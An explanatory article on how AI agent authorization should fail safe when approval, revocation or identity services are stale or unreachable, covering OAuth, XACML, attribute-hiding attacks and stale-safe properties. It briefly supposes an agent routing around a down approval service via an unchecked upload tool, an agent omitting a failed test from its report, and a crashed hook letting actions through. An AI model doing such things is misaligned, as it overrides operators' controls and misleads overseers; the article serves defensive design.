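# When AI agents cannot confirm trust: stale, missing or uncertain authority and how to fail safe

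## What an AI agent relies on to prove its authority

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the steps the model selects, such as reading files, running code or sending requests to other services. Many of those services protect resources such as payment accounts, customer databases or the servers behind a product. Before such a service acts on a request, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that party is allowed what it requests (authorization). Authentication does not guarantee authorization. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for the specific request.

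An agent cannot prove its identity or authority just by asserting them. It relies on identity providers, certificate authorities, token issuers, policy engines and approval services, which usually run on other machines and sometimes belong to other organizations. Each of these is a trust dependency, an outside service or record that a system consults to decide who is acting and what they may do. A trust dependency can crash, respond late or return outdated information. There is some disagreement about how a system should behave when this happens, because refusing every request during an outage also causes harm.

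### One request, from agent to service

A software company might have a release agent that publishes new versions of its product to production, the servers that customers use. The agent holds an access token that is valid from 9:00 to 10:00, but every release also needs a live approval. A human release manager records the approval in an approval service, and the publishing service looks it up when the request comes in. The release agent delegates work to two sub-agents. One builds and tests the package, and the other copies it to the production servers. At 9:40 the package for version 8.1 is ready, and the release agent asks the publishing service to publish it.

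The agent proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. A signature is a value computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement, from a certificate authority that the receiver already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a design for agents that work across organizations and lists what a receiver has to check. An accepted authority must have issued the certificate, the certificate's signature must verify, the identifier in it must match the key that signed the request, the authority must belong to the organization that the certificate names, the date must fall within the validity period, and the certificate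 must not have been revoked. Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or permission before it expires. A service needs current information from outside to check for revocation, but it can run the other checks with only a clock and a list of trusted authorities.

Even easy checks, such as whether a certificate has expired, can stop attacks. Nguyen and Husain ran attacks on a simulated group of organizations. Their baseline system didn't check expiry dates, so attacks with an expired certificate failed only when a model happened to refuse the request, which was 54% of the time. Once the system checked expiry dates, these attacks failed every time.

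Next the publishing service checks the token, a piece of data that carries a permission from the party that granted it to the service that must honor it. Under OAuth, the usual standard for this, a separate authorization server issues the token. The token typically identifies the agent, the person or system the agent acts for, the service that should accept it, and its scope, a list of what the holder may do. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) allows two ways to check a token. Some tokens hold their information in signed, readable form, so the publishing service can validate them on its own. Others are opaque strings, so the service has to call the authorization server to find out what they mean and whether they are still active, a procedure called introspection.

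A service that reads the token itself keeps working when the authorization server is down, but it won't detect that someone has since withdrawn the agent's permission. A service that checks with the server gets current information, but gets no answer during an outage. The same trade-off appears outside OAuth. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank, in a November 2026 talk covered in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, described three ways for a government service to check a grant of authority: hold the record itself, query an authoritative source, or accept portable signed evidence, which works without a connection.

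Once the decision point has the agent's identity and token, it determines whether the action is permitted. It first checks the company's policy, including whether this agent may publish to production and whether there is a release freeze today. It then checks the revocation records, and finally queries the approval service about version 8.1. The enforcement point allows or blocks the action according to the result. The two components may be the same few lines of code in a small system, but in a large one they often run on different machines, which adds a connection that can fail.

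*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. The token carries the grant. A click on "OK" in the agent's own interface may look like the approval, but Kasselman and colleagues hold that it does not by itself authorize anything, and that the agent must tie it to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. On that view, there is reason to keep approvals in a separate service rather than have the agent ask the manager in a chat window. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the language model from access to the agent's credentials, since hidden instructions in a web page or file could cause the model to reveal them.

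Delegation means passing on authority, here from the company to the release agent and from the release agent to its sub-agents. Each step should narrow the permissions and never widen them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this rule scope attenuation. For example, the sub-agent that builds the package does not need to publish it, so its token should not allow publishing.

A cached answer is a stored copy of an earlier result. Systems keep cached answers because consulting several services on every request is slow. The time to live (TTL) is how long a system accepts a credential or cached answer without renewal. The release agent's token is itself a sort of cached answer, because it records the authorization server's 9:00 decision that the agent could publish and remains valid until 10:00, whatever happens in between.

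### Four answers to one question

At 9:40, then, the publishing service asks whether version 8.1 has approval. What it knows after asking is its trust state.

| Answer | What happens at 9:40 | Trust state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The approval service confirms the manager's approval | Confirmed |
| No | The approval service reports that the manager declined or withdrew it | Refused |
| An old yes | The approval service does not respond, but the publishing service has a cached approval from 9:05 | Stale |
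| Nothing | The approval service does not respond, and there is no earlier answer on file | Unknown |

Stale information was true at the last check but may have changed since. A refresh, meaning a successful check with the authoritative source, would turn it back into a confirmed yes or no. The cases in the last two rows cause most of the trouble in practice, because code that stops only when the answer is no lets both of them through.

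The safe principle is that only a confirmed yes may grant consequential authority, which is the power to do something that is hard to undo or that affects other people, such as publishing to production, moving money or deleting records. Under this principle, version 8.1 goes out in the first row and waits in the other three. Refusing an action when the check cannot be completed is called failing closed, and allowing it is called failing open. The release agent can still read documentation and run tests while the release waits.

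Even a live approval is a few milliseconds old by the time the first file moves, so somebody has to choose how old an approval can be and still count as "confirmed". "Unknown" also differs from "refused", because the manager may well have approved the release and the service failed to retrieve the answer. An operator should check what the agent was trying to do after a refusal and check the approval service after an unknown, but can't tell which to do if the software logs both as "denied".

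### Fail-safe defaults

Fail-safe defaults is one of eight design principles for shared computers in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper credits the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser and states it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and specifies the conditions for granting it.

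They argue that designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and that the resulting mistakes are easier to detect when the mechanism works by granting permission. A mistake then tends to shut out somebody who should have got in, and that person complains, so the fault is found quickly. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should have been kept out, and normal use may never reveal it. Suppose the publishing service keeps a list of agents that may publish, and an engineer forgets to add the release agent. The team finds out at the next release. But if the service keeps a list of banned agents, and the engineer forgets to add one that an attacker has taken over, the team may not notice the malicious release because it looks like any other.

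The passage on fail-safe defaults concerns oversights and errors in design, not outages such as an approval service that stops responding. Its argument still applies reasonably well, since people notice a blocked release more readily than an unauthorized one. Complete mediation, another principle in the same paper, fits an outage more closely. It requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extend it to recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when parts of a system are missing. They also want designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and they require remembered results to be updated systematically when authority changes. Both points apply to the 9:05 approval. The paper also gives a precedent for requiring both a token and an approval, observing that a lock with two keys still protects its contents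 if one key is lost or stolen.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a violation as a symptom that calls for careful review. They saw that cutting off a user in the middle of work could be severely disruptive, and that letting the user finish could be unacceptable. They also count unauthorized denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorized reading and changing of information. If the publishing service always fails closed, anyone who can disable the approval service can cause such a denial by halting every release.

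### The standards in late 2026

OAuth handles the permission side. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026), by the identity consultant Heather Flanagan, notes that OAuth has existed for nearly two decades. Version 2.0 dates from 2012. Its successor, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), was still a draft in September 2026. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, planned to submit it for approval in December. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well but lacks a way to follow a chain of them, such as the one from company to release agent to sub-agent. Several IETF drafts aim to add one.

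SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program an identifier and a short-lived credential, which it issues after checking where and how the program runs. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only one entry, SPIFFE together with its IETF counterpart WIMSE, as ready for production use. That entry covers only identity and leaves permission to other systems.

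The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that support it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1. The agent's software sends a token with every request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server and has not expired. The specification's table of authorization errors has three codes, for a missing or invalid token, insufficient permission and a malformed request, but none for a check that the server could not complete.

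An MCP extension for companies lets a company's identity provider decide centrally which servers each user may reach through which programs. As Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains, the provider signs a short-lived statement granting this permission, and the program trades the statement for a token. Security teams can then cut off access in one place, but a failure of the identity provider can prevent programs from getting new tokens for any server.

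The draft by Kasselman and colleagues tries to combine these pieces for agents. The WIMSE group adopted it and had replaced it with a working-group version by September 2026. The draft requires a system to stop using cached decisions and tokens that are no longer valid once it receives notice of a revocation. A service that has lost contact with the source of these notices won't receive them, so a revoked approval in its cache will still look valid.

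Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, sets out ten principles that call for minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Everyday practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string, typically long-lived, that works for whoever holds it. If the release agent and its sub-agents shared one, the company could not revoke it for one agent without stopping all three.

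### What agents change

Most of what an AI agent relies on to prove its authority predates agents. Flanagan found much of the discussion at an IETF meeting familiar, and expects AI to bring back old, poorly solved problems at far greater speed and scale (*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026). Speed matters because a revoked credential rarely stops working everywhere at once, and an agent can do much more than a person before it does.

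Agents also work for a long time on one instruction. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that they can continue well after the user's first interaction and may need more privileges along the way. An approval can go out of date in that time without anybody withdrawing it. For example, suppose the manager approves version 8.1 at 9:05, a test then fails, and the agent rewrites part of the code and rebuilds the package. By 9:40, the approval on file is for the earlier package, which no longer exists.

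Delegation creates more places where authority can remain after it should have ended. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent may carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a retry may repeat an operation when nobody knows the outcome of the first attempt. If the release agent loses its permission at 9:30, the sub-agent that copies files may still hold a working token of its own.

An agent chooses its plan as it goes, whereas an ordinary deployment script can make only the calls fixed in its code. A reviewer can therefore work out in advance which permissions the script needs, and when the approval service is down, the script usually stops with an error. An agent with the goal of publishing version 8.1 might instead look for another route, perhaps an old upload tool that doesn't check for approval. Permission for one path need not cover another, as Zhou and Zhang put it, and an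 agent may have access to tools it is not authorized to use.

In experiments by Nguyen and Husain, some models refused an attack that others carried out, so the model's own judgment was a poor guarantee. This is a strong reason to keep the decision and enforcement points outside the model. Switching on all of their external checks raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84% and added about 174 microseconds per request. The delay would probably be longer in a real deployment, because the simulation ran in a single process and no request had to wait for an approval service across a network.

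## How an access rule should treat a missing answer

A decision point outside the model still needs an instruction for when a check never completes. Many rules lack one because the people who wrote them assumed every check would return a yes or a no.

### Two rules that agree until a service goes silent

Before publishing version 8.1, the publishing service checks with a revocation service whether anyone has revoked the release agent's token. An engineer could write the rule as "deny if revoked" or as "permit only if confirmed not revoked". The two rules are equivalent only when the revocation service replies.

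| Reply from the revocation service | "Deny if revoked" | "Permit only if confirmed not revoked" |
|---|---|---|
| Not revoked | Permit | Permit |
| Revoked | Deny | Deny |
| No reply | Permit | Deny |

The publishing service relies on the revocation service's reports about whether a token is valid. Let *R* stand for "the revocation service has reported this token as revoked" and *V* for "the revocation service has reported this token as valid". The first rule permits the release when *R* is false, and the second permits it when *V* is true. Any reply makes exactly one of *R* and *V* true, so the two rules give the same result. Without a reply, both are false, so the first rule permits the release and the second refuses it.

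Code can easily treat a missing answer as "not revoked" by accident. It may set a variable called "revoked" to false at the start and change it only if a reply arrives, or it may try to download a list of revoked tokens and continue with an empty list when the download fails. The same default is harmless when the question is whether the manager has approved the release, because false then means stop. So a rule such as "missing means false" is safe for some questions and dangerous for others, depending on how they are phrased.

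Three-valued logic avoids this by adding a value for "unknown" to true and false. The negation of unknown is unknown, so if it is unknown whether the token is revoked, it is also unknown whether the token is good. Under the strong convention for "and", false and unknown makes false, since no value of the missing fact could make both parts true. The weak convention returns unknown whenever any part is unknown. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011), which presents a language for writing access policies, uses the weak convention to test whether a policy applies to a request, because under the strong one, a failure in one part of the test could hide that another, mandatory part was missing.

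### XACML and the Indeterminate result

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard from the industry consortium OASIS (2013), allows answers other than yes or no. In version 3.0, a decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (it could not reach a decision). The OASIS drafts of XACML 4.0 and of another policy language, ACAL, include the same four results.

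An Indeterminate result can carry a status code that distinguishes a missing fact from a badly written policy or an internal error. When a fact is missing, the decision point may name it, and the enforcement point may then fetch it and resubmit the request. MCP's authorization errors have no equivalent. Naming missing facts also shows an attacker which facts matter, and OASIS advises doing so only where it does not compromise security.

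A setting called MustBePresent, which the policy writer attaches to each reference to a fact, determines whether a missing fact produces Indeterminate. If the setting is on, it does. If it is off, the decision point gets an empty set of values, and any match against an empty set is false, so a deny rule that looks for "revoked" does not apply. In the text of the standard, the default is off, although the schema requires policy writers to state the setting every time. An error during the lookup gives Indeterminate under either setting. When the setting is off, the result therefore depends on whether the component that gathers the facts reports an outage as an error or as a search that found nothing.

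A policy usually holds several rules, and a combining algorithm turns their results into one. Suppose the publishing service has two rules. The first permits the release if the manager's approval is on file, and the second denies it if the token is revoked. Three of the standard algorithms work as follows:

- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does. If a deny rule could not be evaluated while another rule returned Permit, the result is Indeterminate.
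- Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, and otherwise Deny.
- Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does, and otherwise Permit.

With the approval on file throughout, the results depend on the revocation service:

| Algorithm | Not revoked | Revoked | No reply, MustBePresent on | No reply, MustBePresent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Permit | Deny | Indeterminate | Permit |
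| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-overrides nested inside deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Deny | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit is the loosest of the three for this pair of rules, despite its strict-sounding name. It stops at the first Permit, so the revocation rule has no effect even when the revocation service works. It suits a policy made up entirely of permit rules. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy structure, where it guarantees a definite answer. The last row shows why that works. Deny-overrides combines the two rules first, and the outer layer then turns any result other than Permit into Deny. No algorithm helps in the last column, because the missing fact has already become a false one before the algorithm runs.

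Turning every unknown into Deny, however, hides the difference between unknown and refused. A contributor to the OASIS mailing list for XACML raised this objection in October 2008 and proposed keeping Indeterminate and attaching the effect that the failed rule might have had. XACML 3.0 does something close to this internally. It labels an Indeterminate with D, P or DP, depending on whether the rule or policy could have produced a denial, a permit or either, and drops the label before the result leaves the decision point. In the publishing example, the failed revocation rule gets a D, which deny-overrides uses to account for the possible denial.

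The enforcement point then acts on the result, and the standard defines three kinds. A deny-biased enforcement point allows access only on Permit, and a permit-biased one blocks access only on Deny. For the base kind, the standard leaves behavior on Indeterminate and NotApplicable undefined. Its security notes contradict these definitions by saying that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit. An engineer who read only the notes would expect a guarantee that two of the three kinds do not give. Only a deny-biased enforcement point ensures that an agent that can publish software needs an explicit Permit to do so.

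NotApplicable deserves the same suspicion, because many web servers treat "no policy matches" as permission. OASIS points out that a web address can take several equivalent forms, such as one with percent-encoded characters or one containing "/../". A policy that recognizes only one form will not match the others, so these servers let the request through. The recommended remedy is a final policy that denies any request no other policy matches.

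### Facts that somebody withholds

The missing answers so far have been accidental, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately. Crampton and Morisset describe a company, A, that gives its staff access to its confidential files unless they also work for its competitor, B. Someone who works for both should be denied access. But if that person can hide the record of their job at B, the request looks like one from an ordinary employee of A, and the system permits it. Crampton and Morisset call this an attribute-hiding attack, where an attribute is any named fact in a request. They believed they were the first to identify it.

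An outage can create the same vulnerability. OASIS gives the example of a rule that permits access unless the customer is a credit risk. The rule can let in a customer who is a credit risk if the customer hides the credit record through privacy controls or if the server that holds the record is down. An attacker who can't edit the record may still be able to gain access by knocking out the server.

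*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) works out when a policy is immune to hidden attributes. Its example is an organization with Austrian and French members, in which nobody may review a compatriot's document. For an Austrian's document, one version of the policy denies Austrians and permits everyone else, while another permits French members and denies everyone else. The two give the same answer for anyone with a single nationality. If the request contains no nationality, both are inconclusive, so three-valued logic detects the missing information. It does not detect when a reviewer with both nationalities hides the Austrian one, because the request still contains a nationality. The first policy then changes its answer from deny to permit.

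A policy is resistant if adding facts to a permitted request never turns the permit into a denial. In symbols, for any two requests *q′* ⊆ *q*, if the policy permits *q′*, it also permits *q*. The "deny Austrians" policy fails this test and the "permit French members" policy passes.

Checking every pair of requests is slow, so it helps to have a condition that a reviewer can check by reading the policy. Griesmayer and Morisset rank the possible results of a test from "unknown" at the bottom through "no match" to "match" at the top. A test is weakly monotonic if removing facts from the request never moves its result up the ranking. Plain comparisons such as "nationality is French" have this property, and joining them with "and" preserves it, but negating them can remove it. For example, the test "nationality is not Austrian" fails for the dual national but succeeds once the Austrian nationality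 is removed from the request.

A policy can be open to attack even if all its tests are monotonic. "Deny if Austrian" contains one plain comparison, which is monotonic, but an attacker can avoid the denial by withholding the nationality. This attack is impossible if every test is monotonic, a match can only lead to a permit, and everything else is denied. Withholding facts can then only remove matches, and therefore only remove permits. This reasoning leads to the same rule as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

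A resistant policy can still grant access that the organization wanted to prevent. "Permit French members" lets the dual national review a compatriot's document, whether or not the reviewer hides anything. The organization can fix this by requiring a different fact, "confirmed to have no Austrian nationality", from a registry that has this information. The reviewer can't create that positive statement by leaving something out. "Confirmed not revoked" works the same way. For a company that wants all its vice presidents except one to see financial data, OASIS similarly suggests putting the exception in a separate group, so that the rule no longer needs an "except".

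Agents make this old problem more likely, because an agent often assembles the request that a service uses to make its decision. Suppose the publishing service denies a release if any test failed, and the release agent supplies the test results. If the agent summarizes a long log and omits the one failure, the service publishes version 8.1, even though nobody intended an attack. A rule that requires a signed report from the test system stating that every required test passed would prevent this.

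Policies of realistic size are too complex to check by reading them. Griesmayer and Morisset's tool, ATRAP, first searches for a pair of requests that violates resistance, then tries to prove formally that none exists. Any counterexample or proof it returns is correct, but it sometimes finds neither in a reasonable time.

### What agent systems do when a check fails

Several recent designs for agents explicitly adopt default denial. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that decides on each action before it runs. The layer denies an action if the policy is missing, required information is unavailable or the system itself fails. It can also defer an action to a person. In 200 tests with timeouts or an activated kill switch, it denied or deferred every action.

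In Faramesh, a tool runs an action only if it receives a signed permit for that exact action. If the decision point crashes, no permit exists and nothing runs, even if no programmer anticipated that crash. A system that runs the action unless it receives a "stop" has to handle each kind of failure correctly.

Fatmi's measurements leave some doubt about how complete the barrier was. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, but Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. Under Fatmi's definition, any shortfall in coverage is the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit, which would be about 7 in 10,000. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition. The tests also ran in a single process on one workstation, so they provide little evidence about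 failures between machines.

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) shows how a system can depart from its stated rule in practice. The paper describes a hook for coding agents, a small program that the agent software runs at a fixed point. This one runs before a user's prompt reaches the model. It sends each prompt to a second language model, which decides whether the prompt contains passwords, personal data or other material that should not leave the company. The hook blocks the prompt after any of four errors: no reply within 10 seconds, a reply that is not valid JSON (a standard data format), a failed call to the second model, or a decision value that the hook doesn't recognize.

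In the main test, however, 93 of the 927 replies were not valid JSON, and the system used "fallback extraction" to recover a decision from the text instead of blocking those prompts. This is understandable, because the hook wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts, and blocking every prompt with a malformed reply would have raised that to roughly 13% if those replies were spread evenly. But extraction requires the system to interpret unclear replies, which the strict rule avoided. A program that searches a reply for the word "allow" will also find it in "I cannot allow this". The 3.0% was also measured on a more lenient system than the one in the design section.

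A more reliable checker would remove most of the dilemma. With the same policy file, two other models, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, returned valid JSON every time, but they caught only 89.7% and 86.4% of sensitive prompts, compared with 96.5% for the main classifier. Strict blocking causes little disruption only if the checker rarely fails. When the checker is a language model, its failure rate should include malformed replies as well as network errors.

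### Checks that never ran, and the reliability figures

The same three-way distinction matters when people measure how well an agent behaves. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines fail-closed and fail-open policies for errors in the enforcement path. It also adds a third state, "unevaluated", for an action on which the system reached no verdict, and the software records this state in a separate field.

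Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, the checker crashes on 20, and 76 of the other 80 comply with the rules. The compliance rate is 96% if the 20 count as compliant and 76% if they count as violations. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude the 20, which gives 76 out of 80, or 95%. They argue that either other choice would distort the estimate without anybody noticing.

Leaving cases out can also distort a compliance rate, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' own experiments include an example. They ran pairs of agents through simulated retail and finance tasks, with 2,000 tasks planned for a pair that began with a model from Meta. That model returned 1,365 unusable responses, nearly all of them empty, which left 635 tasks to score. It failed one of those, or 0.16%. If it would have succeeded at every lost task, its true failure rate was 0.05%, and if it would have failed them all, the rate was 68.3%. Bhardwaj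 and colleagues recognize that a model that returns nothing might well have failed the task, so the scored tasks may be a selected group, and they treat the result as only an indication. Anyone who reports a compliance rate should also give the number of unevaluated actions, because it determines how far the true rate could be from the reported one.

Other work from late 2026 uses similar categories. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) counts an Indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules it excludes the verdict from the denominator and reports it separately. That seems right, because a safety rule decides whether something may happen, so doubt has to count against allowing it. A quality score is an estimate, so doubt should widen its range rather than shift it in one direction. *EIO-Agents* (2026) is more detailed, with separate states for invalid evidence,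 incomplete evidence and an evaluator that broke down. All three mean that the evaluation failed, not the agent. It also requires the treatment of an unknown to be specified in advance for each test.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) applies the idea to agents that report a task as finished. A separate program with read-only access checks the state of the service and returns "NotDetermined" if it can't gather enough evidence. The system releases the agent's report only if the program returns "Fulfilled", and the agent's account never counts as evidence.

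Even a naming mismatch can cause a missing value. In an earlier version of the software by Bhardwaj and colleagues, one component stored a result in a nested structure and another stored it under a single flat name. A rule that read the flat name worked during enforcement. During measurement, no service was down, but the rule found no value and evaluated to false without logging an error, so the same contract produced two different compliance rates.

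### Settings in products

One line of configuration often determines whether a widely used product fails open or fails closed. Envoy, a proxy that can check each request with an external authorization service, has a setting called failure_mode_allow. It is off by default, so Envoy refuses requests when the authorization service is unreachable or returns a server error. Kubernetes, which runs software across clusters of machines, can send proposed changes to an outside checker called an admission webhook. The webhook's failurePolicy setting is either Fail (closed) or Ignore (open). The default was Ignore in the beta version of the API and became Fail in the stable version, so a team that never set the value may not know which one it has.

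Hooks in coding agents can fail open in a less visible way. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in 2025, a hook script that exits with code 2 blocks the action it was checking. If it exits with any other nonzero code, including the 1 that a crashed Python script normally returns, the action goes ahead. A bug that crashes a security hook can therefore let an action through, unless the hook's author catches every error and exits with 2. The standard catalog of software weaknesses lists this general fault as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely".

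### Faults to inject

The reliable way to test an access rule is to cause each failure on purpose, using a fake version of each trust dependency and a request that would otherwise succeed. Reading the configuration is not enough, as PolicyGuard's malformed replies show. Two control runs come first, one with a real yes and one with a real no, because a publishing service that refuses everything would pass every other test. In the failure runs that follow, version 8.1 must stay unpublished and the log must show "unknown" rather than "refused", except where the list specifies a different result.

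1. Timeout. Accept the connection and never reply. Then send a yes after the deadline and see whether the late answer releases the package.
2. Error code. Return a server error, and in a separate run a "too many requests" error, which programs often handle in a different piece of code.
3. Malformed reply. Cut the reply off halfway. Then send a sentence that contains the word "approved" but means the opposite.
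4. Empty list. Return a well-formed reply with nothing in it. An empty list of approvals must block the release. An empty list of revocations may be genuine, so here the test is whether the service can tell a complete list from a failed lookup, for example by a signed count of entries.
5. Missing field. Delete the field that the rule reads, then restore it under a slightly different name.
6. Crashed checker. Kill the decision point in the middle of a request and confirm that the enforcement point does not take the lost connection for a yes.

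## How old trust information may be

Even when a trust check succeeds, the service has to decide how long to rely on the result. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) defines four precise properties for this problem, each of which a system either has or lacks.

### Why some staleness is unavoidable

The authoritative record, the decision point and the enforcement point usually sit on different machines, so information about a change takes time to travel between them. On a fast network the delay is a few milliseconds, which Krishnan and colleagues ignore. They study delays of minutes, hours or days, for example when part of a network loses its connection. They consider eliminating stale information impractical, so they ask how a system can use it safely.

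Their analysis leaves out the delay before a change reaches the record. If a company dismisses an employee but doesn't record it until the next day, even a fresh check before then returns the wrong answer. Similarly, an agent that an attacker has taken over remains in good standing until someone notices. The age of an answer doesn't include this delay, because it counts only the time since the last check with the record.

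### The four stale-safe properties

Suppose the release agent has a new token, valid from 10:00 to 11:00, and version 8.2 is ready to publish. Let *q* be the time the agent's request arrives, *a* the time the publishing service acts on it, and *r* the time of the last refresh before *a*. All four properties require that the refresh at *r* confirmed the agent's authority for this action, but they place different limits on *r* and *q*.

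| Property | When the last refresh must happen | Limits on age |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stale safety | Before the action, even if before the request | None |
| Strong stale safety | After the request and before the action (*q* < *r* < *a*) | None |
| Timely weak stale safety | Before the action, even if before the request | *a* − *r* ≤ *L*₁ and *a* − *q* ≤ *L*₂ |
| Timely strong stale safety | After the request and before the action | *a* − *r* ≤ *L*₁ and *a* − *q* ≤ *L*₂ |

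The original definitions use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that software can check a design against them. They also require that, if the service refreshes more than once after the request, each of those refreshes confirms the authority. Krishnan and colleagues admit that this may be too strict for someone who loses a permission and regains it while a request waits. The definitions also limit each request to one action, so a retry needs a new request.

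Suppose the publishing service refreshes its trust information at 10:00, which shows that the agent may publish version 8.2. An administrator revokes that permission at 10:05. The agent sends its request at 10:10, and at 10:11 the service is about to publish without refreshing again.

- Weak stale safety allows the release, because the last refresh returned a yes.
- Strong stale safety refuses it, because no refresh has happened since 10:10. If the service refreshed now, it would learn of the revocation.
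- Timely weak stale safety with a five-minute cap on the refresh also refuses it, because the refresh is 11 minutes old.

The five-minute cap stops this release without detecting the revocation. It would have stopped the release even if nobody had revoked anything, and it would have allowed a release at 10:04 even if the revocation had come at 10:01.

Strong stale safety is always stricter than weak, but it is not always stricter than timely weak. Suppose the service refreshes at 10:11, confirms the agent's authority, and then leaves the release in a queue until 15:00. Strong stale safety allows this because the refresh came between the request and the action, but the five-minute cap does not. A pipeline with long queues therefore needs the timely strong form. It also needs the limit on the age of the request, *L*₂. Without the limit, a service could refresh at 14:59 and find the agent's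 authority intact, although the agent had asked for the release almost five hours earlier and might no longer want it.

Even the timely strong form leaves a short gap between the refresh and the effect, in which a revocation can go unseen.

### A refresh covers only what existed at the time

Weak stale safety rules out a common mistake, though it sounds lenient. Krishnan and colleagues illustrate this with a group that shares encrypted documents. A central server keeps the list of members, and each member's computer keeps a periodically refreshed copy of that member's record. A trusted program on the computer decides whether to open a document, even when the computer is offline. The policy lets current members open any document added since they joined.

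Suppose one document was added to the group before the computer's last refresh and another was added after it. An ordinary check allows access to both, because the stored record still lists the person as a member. But the administrator may have removed that person after the refresh and before the newer document was added, in which case the person never had a right to it. Weak stale safety therefore allows access only to the older one. Krishnan and colleagues fix their design by making the program refresh before it decides on any document added since the last refresh. Members can still read older documents offline.

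If version 8.2 enters the release queue at 10:07, a cache refresh at 10:00 cannot have confirmed anyone's authority to publish it. A cache entry that records only "the release agent may publish" doesn't show which version that authority covers, so the entry should also identify the version.

Krishnan and colleagues are less worried about the older document, because the administrator can assume the group has already released its contents to that person. This assumption is weaker for agents, because an agent may have permission to read a large customer database but have opened only a few records. Every further record it opens after the revocation is a new disclosure.

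### Why changes need the strong form

For reading, Krishnan and colleagues treat the choice between the weak and strong forms as a trade-off between security and usability. The weak form lets people work offline, while the strong form requires contact with the server before every access. They prefer the strong form for changes to data, because others may use the altered data before the server can undo the change. In their example, a removed member whose computer has not yet refreshed adds malicious code to the group, and other members run it.

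Customers may install a malicious version 8.2 within minutes of its publication, and withdrawing it from the server doesn't remove it from their machines. The publishing service should therefore refresh its trust information after receiving each request to publish, even if it accepts hour-old information for requests to read the release notes.

However, whether an action reads or changes data is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone. Nobody can take back a password or a medical record once an agent has read it and sent it elsewhere, so reads of secrets should also use the strong form. A change to a private draft may not need it.

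### Several facts that were never true together

Most decisions depend on more than one fact, and a service may refresh them at different times. Suppose the publishing service requires that the release agent is on duty and that there is no release freeze. It confirms the first at 10:00 and the second at 10:06, and it publishes at 10:07. Each answer was correct when the service received it, and neither is more than seven minutes old.

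But at 10:02 a manager took the agent off duty. At 10:05 the manager lifted the freeze so that an engineer could make an urgent repair by hand. The manager had made sure that the agent was never on duty while the freeze was off. A ten-minute limit on the age of each fact does not catch the error.

Lee and Winslett (2006), in *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)*, studied systems that collect certified facts from many parties over a long period. They showed that the most intuitive notion of consistency sometimes fails to give even basic safety guarantees, and they proposed stricter notions that a system can enforce with little overhead. Policies can also be out of date. *Enforcing Policy and Data Consistency of Cloud Transactions* (Iskander, Wilkinson and colleagues) warns that cloud databases can make unsafe decisions when either credentials or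 policies are in inconsistent states.

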